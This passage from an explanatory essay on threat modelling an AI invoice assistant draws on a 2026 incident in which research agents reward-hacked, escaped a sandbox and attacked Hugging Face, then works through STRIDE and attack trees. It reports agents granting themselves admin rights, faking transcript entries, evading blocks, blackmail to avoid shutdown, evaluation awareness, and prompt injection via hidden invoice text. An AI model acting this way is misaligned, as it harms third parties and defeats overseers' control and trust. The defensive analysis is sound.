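A more serious weakness is that the investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summarised the malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or that its description was dishonest. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose. The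 transcripts also had gaps, and at least 7 per cent contained entries faked by the agents under investigation.

All this makes the percentages for motives rough, but it casts much less doubt on the break-in itself, which OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found in the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion and had found an OpenAI server's address in its own investigation.

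### Alignment and security both failed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to misaligned models, missing safeguards and a slow response to early warnings.

The main alignment problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way of setting the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and used them to change the time, and training rewarded this too. Both are real examples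 of the process that Shah and colleagues had imagined, in which a coding system learns to get its changes accepted instead of writing good code.

The research model also rarely gave up. Agents that spent longer reasoning about a task were more likely to end up on the message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also reports patterns of unauthorised communication and readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

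The software service inside the sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, and the safeguards that might have caught the agents were not running. People also missed warnings. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

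OpenAI has since estimated that the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that the chain-of-thought monitors it now runs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, but they are still a reason not to assume that a commercial product would behave like the July agents.

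The model might have stayed in the sandbox if it had reported that the task was impossible and stopped, or if the sandbox had been secure. A team that treats the incident purely as a security matter will repair the software service but keep using a model that looks for other gaps to exploit.

### OpenAI's advice for threat models

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Its main conclusion for threat models is that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, moves one step at a time, or is limited by what a few people can keep track of. Agents can share discoveries, pursue many routes at once, and combine small weaknesses, such as an exposed password and an excessive permission, into a route that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately. OpenAI therefore recommends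 several independent controls for each security goal and advises against treating any single one as fully reliable.

Most of this advice concerns outsiders. OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to build groups of agents like this one on purpose, which would put the agents in the tool role. That fear is reasonable, but it is odd to stress it after an incident in which a company was testing its own agents. For an ordinary business, the more direct lesson is that its own assistant may combine permissions in ways nobody planned.

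The invoice assistant has no hacking tasks and doesn't work alongside a thousand other agents, and we can't infer from the July incident how likely it is to misbehave. But it could face the same kind of pressure. Suppose the company tells it to clear every invoice by Friday, and one invoice has no matching order. If an old email in the inbox contains a manager's password for the ordering system, the assistant could use it to create the missing order and then pay the invoice. It would have finished its work, and the payment would pass the fixed rule because the invoice would now have a matching order.

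### How often does this happen?

Some of the earlier evidence came from simulations. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models were willing to use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* points out that the experiment nudged them towards bad behaviour and that no real blackmail took place. The study showed that models could behave this way under pressure, but it was weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

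METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR collected the cases for its Frontier Risk Report, which appeared in May 2026 and drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

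In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR reached that conclusion before July, when agents in small trials faked parts of their own transcripts.

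The 44 cases can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks they came from. METR chose 18 from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's publications, probably more because Anthropic publishes a lot than because its models behave badly. The list would show no incidents for a company that hid them or never noticed them.

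Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe a much larger body of ordinary work at Google DeepMind, where a monitor reviewed a million tasks by coding agents and passed suspicious ones to people. Most of the events it flagged did not come from adversarial intent. Often the agent had misread its instructions or been too eager to reach the user's goal. This is the best reason to think that an ordinary company will see agents making mistakes far more often than acting with adversarial intent, although Shah and Flynn don't state how many events the monitor flagged or what the remaining ones were.

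Overeagerness also covers both mistakes and knowing rule-breaking. An agent might delete a folder because it wrongly takes it for rubbish, or delete one it was told to keep because the folder stands in the way of finishing its task. The second case would count as misalignment under the definition that Shah and colleagues published a year earlier, and "too eager to reach the goal" fairly describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its account of Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models. The misbehaviour it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, and was aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own.

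Models can misbehave much more often in hacking tests, where they have fewer safeguards and stronger incentives to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

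Four other cases are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the systems were real. If a model believed what it had been told, it made a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because it lacked a fact about its surroundings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This result is only partly reassuring, because just 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

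A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake, so it may misbehave more or less often in testing than in use. In audits of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

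### Does "adversary" claim too much?

Many people object to calling software an "adversary" because an adversary has a purpose and bears someone ill will, whereas a language model produces whatever its training has made likely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the Hugging Face attack as "textbook reward hacking", in which the model had a narrow objective and the means to pursue it, and optimised for the score.

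That seems right as a description of the cause. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. METR looked for attempts to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, and found only rare, weak ones. Taking "adversary" to mean an enemy would have led to mostly wrong predictions, namely sabotage and careful concealment from humans.

A threat model can assume that an assistant might work against our controls without explaining why it would. This planning assumption is justified if such behaviour is possible and the harm would be serious compared with the effort of preparing for it. Claiming that the assistant wants to harm us would take strong evidence about what is going on inside the model. Banks similarly require two signatures on large payments without believing that their cashiers are thieves. Shah and Flynn describe Google DeepMind's approach as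 a cautious assumption that a capable agent might not share its developer's goals, which leads them to plan for it as they would for a possible rogue employee.

The threat model has to assume an adversary, not just a faulty part, because the agents looked for ways around obstacles. A faulty payment server doesn't look for another way to send the money when a rule blocks it. When Hugging Face's systems blocked connections from known relay servers, an agent looked for relays that would pass as home internet users. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a password, another agent considered disguising the password. A defence that works against random faults can fail against a system that keeps trying alternatives, whether or not that system has real intent.

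Developers already describe behaviour this way, without making claims about motives. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that when a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. The card calls this reckless, and a footnote explains that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

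The Cloud Security Alliance rejects talk of motives but recommends much the same plan. It argues that nobody can list everything a model might do, so companies should limit what the model can do and enforce the limit from outside. It goes too far in calling controls based on predicting a model's behaviour "the wrong approach entirely", since OpenAI's later tests suggest that the instructions and software from its commercial products can together change that behaviour a great deal. But a company can decide which payments a model can make without first settling what the model intends.

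The objection is valid when a team decides where to look for trouble. A team that imagines its invoice assistant as an enemy will search the assistant's notes for signs of a plot. The incidents of 2026 suggest starting with tasks that the assistant can't complete honestly but gets credit for completing anyway, such as processing an invoice that has no matching order and that it can't return to the accounts department.

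## What does STRIDE find, and miss, when applied to an assistant?

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that security teams use to work out what could go wrong with a system. Microsoft adopted it long before anyone connected a language model to a payment system, but its categories cover much of what could go wrong with the invoice assistant. Whether a team finds those threats depends a good deal on how it draws the assistant in its diagram of the system.

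### A checklist from 1999

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams the six STRIDE categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. *20 Years of STRIDE*, from Adam Shostack's consultancy, Shostack + Associates, calls it revolutionary. A paper from that time by Shostack, who later ran threat modelling at Microsoft, had presented experts' conclusions, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg offered a structure that others could use to find threats themselves.

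Each category describes the failure of a property that a secure system should have. Spoofing, for example, is a failure of authentication, which means establishing who somebody is. To apply the categories, a team draws a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element, as Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, explain. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, and data flows are the arrows between elements. Outside parties are the people and systems that the team does not control. Trust boundaries go on top as dotted lines. The team then takes the elements one at a time and asks about the threats that usually affect that kind of element:

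| Threat | Property that fails | Process | Data store | Data flow | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Yes | | | Yes |
| Tampering: changing data or code improperly | Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation | Yes | If it is a log | | Yes |
| Information disclosure: showing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
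| Denial of service: making a system slow or unusable | Availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers without permission | Authorisation | Yes | | | |

This table is based on experience, not theory. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traces it to an unpublished analysis of known security flaws and says it concentrates on problems for which Microsoft issued updates. He does not claim it applies everywhere. A blank cell therefore means Microsoft seldom had to fix that kind of problem in the software of the time, which is weak evidence that the problem will be rare in an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

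The categories also overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* describes them as not being a rigorous classification, since someone who gains extra privileges may use those privileges to tamper with data. Noticing a threat matters more than putting it in the right category.

### Six categories and three roles

Here is one threat to the invoice assistant's owner for each category and role:

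| | Victim role | Tool role | Adversary role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes in the cleaning firm's name, and the assistant believes it | An intruder gives orders through the clerk's stolen session | The assistant logs in to the ordering system as a manager |
| Tampering | Hidden text gets the assistant to note that the firm needs no purchase orders | The clerk has the assistant note an approval that nobody gave | The assistant creates an order to match an invoice |
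| Repudiation | The supplier denies hiding any text, and the company has kept only the assistant's summary | The clerk blames the assistant for a payment, and no log shows who ordered it | The assistant records a telephone confirmation that never took place |
| Information disclosure | Hidden text gets the assistant to put another supplier's bank details in a payment reference | The clerk asks which suppliers' invoices nobody questions, and tells an accomplice | The assistant searches old emails for a manager's password |
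| Denial of service | A supplier sends thousands of long attachments | An intruder orders the assistant to hold every payment | The assistant rejects difficult invoices to keep its queue short |
| Elevation of privilege | A supplier who may only submit invoices gets one approved | The clerk has the assistant split an 8,000-euro invoice to get under the 5,000-euro limit | The assistant finds that it can edit the fixed rule and raises its own limit |

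The entries in the victim column stay close to the original definitions. Kohnfelder and Garg's description of tampering includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly. Prompt injection also resembles two of their examples of elevation of privilege: a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is Hardy's confused deputy, and a trusted process that runs untrusted data as code.

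The columns, however, come from the three roles, not from STRIDE. A team using only STRIDE's six headings could list one threat under each, all involving a hostile supplier, and believe it had finished.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three threat modelling methods on a real business system that somewhat resembles the invoice assistant. The system, which uses language models for part of its work, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then produces market reports. The researchers compared each method's results with a list of ten risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a community of software security practitioners. A method based on STRIDE did not list prompt injection, while the other two found it in every AI-assisted process. None of the three found excessive agency, which means giving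 a model more power or independence than is safe.

The comparison covered one system, and the STRIDE-based method was an adaptation for AI services rather than the plain checklist. The method also did better than its score suggests. It flagged "evasion", in which an outsider crafts input to change a model's behaviour or get around the intended processing, and the white text on the invoice fits that description well. The researchers credited a method with an OWASP risk only when the match was clear, so part of the miss may be due to labelling. That explanation is less convincing for excessive agency, which all three methods missed and which is the most important risk if the assistant itself is the adversary.

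### Inside or outside the boundary

Suppose the team draws the invoice assistant as a process inside the company's boundary, next to the payment system. All six STRIDE threats apply to the assistant, and most of the resulting questions are about protecting it, such as whether somebody could impersonate a clerk to it, alter its notes or overload it. The arrow from the assistant to the payment system doesn't cross a boundary, so the team gives that arrow little attention.

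Some teams ignore such arrows. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, divided the system into eight trust zones and assumed that data flows within a zone were secure. A company that followed this rule and put the assistant in the same zone as the payment system would not examine the assistant's payment requests for threats.

Hernan and colleagues describe a disagreement over arrows of this kind, which stay inside a trust boundary. A strict theorist would say that a team need not worry about them, because it trusts everything inside the boundary, and a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues suggest examining the more exposed flows first and spending less effort on the internal ones. That is sensible for ordinary software, but a stranger's email can affect what the assistant sends to the payment system,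 so that internal arrow is more exposed than it looks.

If the team moves the assistant outside the boundary, the team's attention shifts to the payment system, which must now treat each request as untrusted. It has to check that the payee is genuine and that there is evidence someone ordered the work. Hernan and colleagues made the same move with a system that collected figures from salespeople's laptops. Their first diagram showed the company's software on each laptop, but the revised one showed only outside parties, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software.

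*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) recommends treating language models as potential attackers and denying them any access that one would not give an attacker. Taken literally, this would rule out the invoice assistant, which can pay out up to 5,000 euros at a time. A more practical version is that the payment system should require evidence for a payment beyond the assistant's own statement. Brauchler was mainly concerned about models that outsiders manipulate, but the payment system needs the same check if the assistant goes wrong by itself, because the request looks identical.

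The company needs both drawings, because drawing the assistant only as an outside party would also miss threats. Only two of the six, spoofing and repudiation, apply to an outside party, so nobody would ask how a supplier could tamper with the assistant or use its privileges.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE breaks down for AI agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The invoice assistant fits this description because it is a running program, keeps notes, carries text from emails into payment requests, and chooses whom to pay.

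Bishop Fox's example is an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel details in an internal database. Replacing it with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. In a later version, the agent buys tickets from outside vendors and can write to the database of approvals. A vendor's reply might contain instructions to skip approval, or the agent might grant an approval that nobody authorised. For this version, Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO, one of several frameworks that adapt threat modelling to AI. Others include STRIDE-AI and *ASTRIDE* (2025).

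STRIDE has limits when applied to an assistant, but it can treat the agent itself as a possible source of threats without a new framework. Bishop Fox's STRIDE list for the simplest version includes an agent that impersonates someone, denies having used the database and gains permissions that nobody intended. A team can also draw one assistant as several elements in a data-flow diagram, with a circle for the model and a separate store for its notes. Shostack says in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) that these diagrams need no extension to include language models.

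### Harm within granted permissions

The clerk's original fraud is missing from the table of eighteen threats. The clerk and the assistant both stay within their permissions and the log records everything correctly, so on the usual reading none of STRIDE's six security properties has failed.

In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) explains this by distinguishing authorisation from authority. Authorisation checks whether someone may perform an action, and elevation of privilege covers people who get around that check. Authority is everything someone in a given position can cause, including harm they cause without breaking a rule. Beyer wants teams to ask "what can this actor cause?" as well as whether an action can succeed. He is promoting his own method, which grew out of work on blockchain systems and has not been tested empirically, but the distinction doesn't depend on that method.

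Kohnfelder and Garg acknowledged this problem in a section on threats "beyond the basic" ones, where they wrote that Microsoft could do very little to protect a system from a rogue administrator. They thought that software could never fully prevent such abuse and that customers would also need policies and procedures. Product teams still had to consider these threats and justify any they left unaddressed. The same section covers "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates its user's privacy, intentionally or not. This is probably the closest the 1999 paper comes to describing an assistant that acts against its owner, although its example is a program that sends a user's details back to its vendor.

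A broader reading of integrity closes much of this gap. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data and resources being changed only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people". The clerk is an appropriate person, but paying for cleaning that nobody did is not an appropriate change to the company's bank balance. The fraud therefore counts as tampering, provided the company has written down what "appropriate" means.

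Beyer calls such a statement a critical invariant, something that must stay true whatever else happens. For the invoice assistant, one could be that the company pays only for work it ordered and received. Every version of the 4,800-euro payment breaks this invariant, including the honest mistake over the cancelled job. Without it, the team has no standard for judging a permitted payment to be wrong.

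### Normal steps that add up to an attack

Kohnfelder and Garg warned that a sophisticated attack can have several steps, with one minor break-in leading to another. With an assistant, none of the steps has to be a break-in. *AGATE* (2026) describes compositional attacks, in which each operation can be legitimate and the harm depends on the operations' order, their details and who authorised them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, reports that attackers can redirect a task through substeps that seem valid, which checks on single steps can miss.

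Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, uses EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to argue that reviewing components separately misses such attacks. He imagines reviewing four parts of a similar assistant. The mailbox has proper access controls. The system filters retrieved documents and does not directly trust them. Only authorised people can reach the model and its standing instructions. Every tool is on an approved list. Each part passes, yet an outsider's email can travel through all four and cause confidential data to leak. A reviewer who applied STRIDE to the whole path would see information disclosure at the end of it.

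Schneider's point is right, but EchoLeak is not the best illustration of it. His review is hypothetical and doesn't record what Microsoft's engineers did. It also passes the retrieval step on the grounds that the system doesn't directly trust retrieved text, but the attack was possible because Copilot would follow instructions in that text. A more careful review of that component would have found the weakness.

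The clerk's split invoice is a clearer example. The assistant makes two payments of 4,000 euros to a genuine supplier, and the fixed rule correctly approves each one. The company loses the protection of its limit only because both payments are for the same invoice. Someone has to ask about the total to find the problem, because questions about a single payment won't reveal it.

A variant called STRIDE per interaction partly addresses this. The team examines each interaction in the diagram instead of each element, as *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes, so it can consider what the sender and receiver assume about each other. But it still examines one exchange at a time, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) points out that an attack may cross several boundaries in sequence. A poisoned note crosses one of the seven boundaries that the paper identifies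 in agent systems, the one between an agent's memory and its future sessions.

Hernan and colleagues at Microsoft concede that they cannot prove that a system built from safe components is itself safe, even when spoofing is the only threat considered. They add that threats often appear when someone joins two systems and breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

Checking every path would take too long. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The table of elements gives 166 combinations of element and threat for this system, before counting any logs, and the elements can be combined into many more paths. In practice, a team has to pick a few outcomes it most wants to avoid and work backwards from them, usually with attack trees.

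### A component that changes after the review

A data-flow diagram shows a system at one moment, but an assistant can change without anyone redrawing it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who alters an agent's tools while its identity credentials stay the same, so another system that checks only those credentials would not detect the change. Changes can also happen without an attacker. If the AI developer replaces the model inside the invoice assistant with a newer version, the diagram stays the same, although the new model may respond differently to hidden text or to an impossible task. A new model or a changed tool is therefore as good a reason to repeat the review as a new permission.

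Changes during a single task are harder to handle. An assistant may start with only the company's instructions, then read an invoice. A supplier may now be steering it through that invoice, even though its code and permissions haven't changed. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by rechecking the rules before each action, because what an agent should be allowed to do can change as it works.

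The team can show the change on an ordinary diagram by drawing the assistant twice, once before it reads outside text and once after, with a trust boundary between the two. The invoice assistant must read an invoice before paying it, so every payment request comes from the version that a supplier may have influenced.

This method works less well for the adversary role, because nobody knows where to put the line. No single document turned the agents that attacked Hugging Face against their instructions. A team can guess which circumstances might turn its own assistant, but drawing the assistant as an outside party from the start is safer.

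### Redrawing the diagram for each role

All three gaps look smaller once a team accepts that STRIDE's categories describe what fails, regardless of who causes it. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. To account for a new possible cause, a team therefore needs to redraw the system diagram but doesn't need to add a category.

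For the payment to the cleaning firm, the team would begin with the supplier outside the boundary and the assistant inside it. Under elevation of privilege, it would then look for ways that someone who may only submit invoices could get one approved, such as the white text. Next, the team would treat anyone who holds a clerk's login as a possible attacker, which covers both the dishonest clerk and the thief. Finally, it would put the assistant outside the payment system and find that the system accepts any payment from it that satisfies the fixed rule. The company could strengthen that rule by requiring a matching order from a system that the assistant cannot change.

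Even critics of STRIDE have come close to this approach. In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider says that STRIDE still works for individual components, and advises teams to treat every agent as a possible adversary with "two faces". The agent may go rogue, or someone may hijack it and turn it against its user.

STRIDE is also useful for the conventional software around a model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) audited OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, by applying STRIDE at each trust boundary. It examined what data an attacker could send across the boundary, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood in between. Four of the six STRIDE categories were relevant.

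STRIDE does not tell teams to redraw anything, which weakens the redrawing argument. Someone on the team must already suspect the assistant, and the study of the email system suggests that this does not happen reliably. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds a short list of prompts for the parts that use language models. Under the over-reliance prompt, the team considers what decisions the model makes and what it controls. This could lead the team to consider the model as an adversary without discussing its motives. Shostack would probably welcome that, since another prompt is a warning against crediting models with human intentions.

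### Likelihood and motive

A STRIDE review does not rank the threats it lists. White text on an invoice and an assistant that raises its own payment limit get one cell each in the table, although the company has much better evidence about how often the white text might work. Microsoft once added a scoring scheme called DREAD to rank threats. Shostack complained in 2008 that it seemed to add numbers without defining their scales, which risked making a guess look like a calculation. According to Beyer, Microsoft later dropped the scores as too subjective.

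Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* now advises against multiplying impact by likelihood in very large AI systems, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can still occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. It recommends that teams prioritise risks by how severe the harm would be and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while people can handle rare ones.

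A company that processes 300 invoices a month would wait almost 280 years on average for a one-in-a-million failure, so it could reasonably give likelihood more weight than Microsoft does. It would struggle to find a believable figure, though. Competitions provide rough success rates for prompt injection, but nobody has a comparable rate for an ordinary office assistant that knowingly works against its owner.

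STRIDE leaves out the attacker's motive for a practical reason. Shostack notes that attacker-centred methods sometimes try to estimate the attacker's resources, abilities and motives, which is hard for a company that sells the same software to many customers with different enemies. The owner of a single invoice assistant knows far more about who might gain from a false payment.

Knowing what each party wants helps the owner decide where to look. A crooked supplier wants money in a particular account. The clerk wants a share of it and wants someone else to be blamed, so the owner should also check for gaps in the log. An assistant that has learned to keep its queue short has no use for the money. It may pay a false invoice one day and reject a genuine one the next, since both shorten the queue. A fraud check that looks for unusual payments could catch the supplier or the clerk, but it would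 miss the genuine invoices that the assistant rejects.

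## How can an attack tree include a component that may be an attacker?

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from one outcome an attacker wants and works backwards through the ways to reach it. Unlike STRIDE, it can help a team rank threats, because the team can put a number on each step and combine the numbers to find which route matters most. The usual arithmetic assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that each action belongs either to an attacker or to a defender. Neither assumption fits the invoice assistant well, because one copy of a model requests the payments and another copy reviews them.

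### From a safe to a server

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), the magazine article that made the method popular, uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. Steps that only work together form an AND node. To overhear the combination, for example, a thief must eavesdrop on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud. The team keeps splitting steps until each is simple enough to judge on its own.

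An AND node costs the sum of its steps, because the attacker has to pay for all of them, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If that person's employer raises their pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

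The cost rule works badly for the invoice assistant. Suppose forging an invoice takes a supplier 50 euros' worth of effort and a clerk wants 1,000 euros to approve it. The tool role requires both, so it costs 1,050 euros, while putting white text on the invoice requires only the supplier's effort and costs 50. A misaligned assistant spends nothing, so its branch would always be the cheapest, and the cost at the top of the tree would stay at zero whatever the company did about suppliers and clerks. A team that wants all three roles in one tree needs to use probabilities instead of costs.

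The tree also needs to show defences. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) describes trees in which the team can attach a countermeasure to any attack, a further attack to that countermeasure, and so on. In the paper's example, a company that stores customers' data hires a security guard to stop burglars. The guard carries keys to every room, so a burglar might bribe him, overpower him or steal the keys, and the company installs cameras to prevent that.

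Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, give the rules for calculating an attack's chance of success when all the actions are independent:

- For an AND node, multiply the chances of the steps: p × q.
- For an OR node, take one minus the chance that every option fails: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q).
- For an attack with a countermeasure, multiply the attack's chance by the chance that the defence fails: p × (1 − d).

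They apply these rules to an attack on a server in which every action, including the defender's firewall, has a 40 per cent chance of success. An insider needs both a connection to the internal network and somebody's password (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). A thief could carry the server away (0.4). For an outsider to get in, the attack must succeed and the firewall must fail (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (0.84 × 0.6 × 0.76), or about 62 per cent.

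Security researchers already draw attack trees for AI systems. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) used them to judge how likely various harms were in a personal assistant running on OpenClaw, and how far network isolation and tighter permissions would limit the damage from a successful injection. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds attack–defence trees whose paths run through users, a web application, the language model and external tools. A path through the model is a natural way to show it as a victim. The invoice company's tree also needs a path that starts at the model, to show it as an attacker.

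### A tree for a wrongful payment

The company puts "a wrongful payment leaves the company" at the top of its tree, as an OR node with one branch for each role. Each branch is an AND node with three parts:

- Someone or something causes the assistant to submit a wrongful payment. This is an outsider in the victim role, a person with access in the tool role, and the assistant itself in the adversary role.
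- The fixed rule misses the payment.
- The reviewing copy of the model misses it too.

Suppose that, in a given year, the chance of such a submission is 5 per cent through manipulation, 2 per cent through misuse and 1 per cent through misalignment. Suppose the rule and the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of wrongful payments. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Honest mistakes would need a fourth branch.

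If the two defences fail independently, a wrongful payment gets past both one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). The first column of results in the table below uses that assumption.

The second column accounts for the reviewer being a copy of the assistant. White text that fooled one copy may well fool the other, so suppose the reviewer misses half of the manipulated payments. If training taught the model to prefer a short queue to correct payments, both copies have that preference, so suppose the reviewer misses every misaligned payment. It still catches nine in ten of the clerk's.

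In the third column, a misaligned assistant also knows the fixed rule. It submits only payments of up to 5,000 euros to listed suppliers, so the rule never stops it.

| Branch | Submitted in a year | Independent defences | Reviewer shares the weakness | Misaligned assistant also keeps within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 5% | 5% × 10% × 10% = 0.05% | 5% × 10% × 50% = 0.25% | 0.25% |
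| Misused | 2% | 2% × 10% × 10% = 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Misaligned | 1% | 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01% | 1% × 10% × 100% = 0.10% | 1% × 100% × 100% = 1.00% |
| At least one | | about 0.08% | about 0.37% | about 1.3% |

The bottom row follows from the OR rule:

- Independent defences: 1 − (0.9995 × 0.9998 × 0.9999) = 0.0008
- Shared weakness: 1 − (0.9975 × 0.9998 × 0.9990) = 0.0037
- Shared weakness, and within the rule: 1 − (0.9975 × 0.9998 × 0.9900) = 0.0127

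With chances this small, adding up the branches gives almost the same answers.

The total risk rises about sixteenfold, from once in 1,250 years to once in about 80, although nobody has become more likely to submit a wrongful payment. The misaligned branch's share of the risk grows from an eighth, the smallest of any branch, to almost four-fifths. The company could easily overlook this if it tested the reviewer only on frauds by dishonest clerks, because it would correctly measure a 10 per cent miss rate and then use that figure in two branches where it is wrong.

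### Why defences fail together

A shared failure is a single cause that defeats several defences at once, so they are weaker together than they look separately. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, discusses a simple way to include shared failures in the calculation. For two defences, if a shared cause defeats both with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the chance that both fail is c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂.

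If two defences each miss 10 per cent of attacks independently, and a common cause defeats both 2 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail is about 3 per cent. Independent failures contribute only 1 per cent because their probabilities multiply, while the common cause contributes the other 2 per cent. If the company made both defences ten times better but left the common cause alone, the total would fall only to about 2 per cent.

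Extra defences can still help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a very high level of safety usually requires several layers, because no single technique is dependable enough. How much another layer adds depends on what it has in common with the others.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment from before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. Other researchers recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found that many failures coincided. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, come from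 the same developer or have the same base architecture. A copy of the invoice assistant has the same developer, architecture and weights, so it would probably make many of the same errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

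where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they are independent. The result can never exceed the error rate of the better model.

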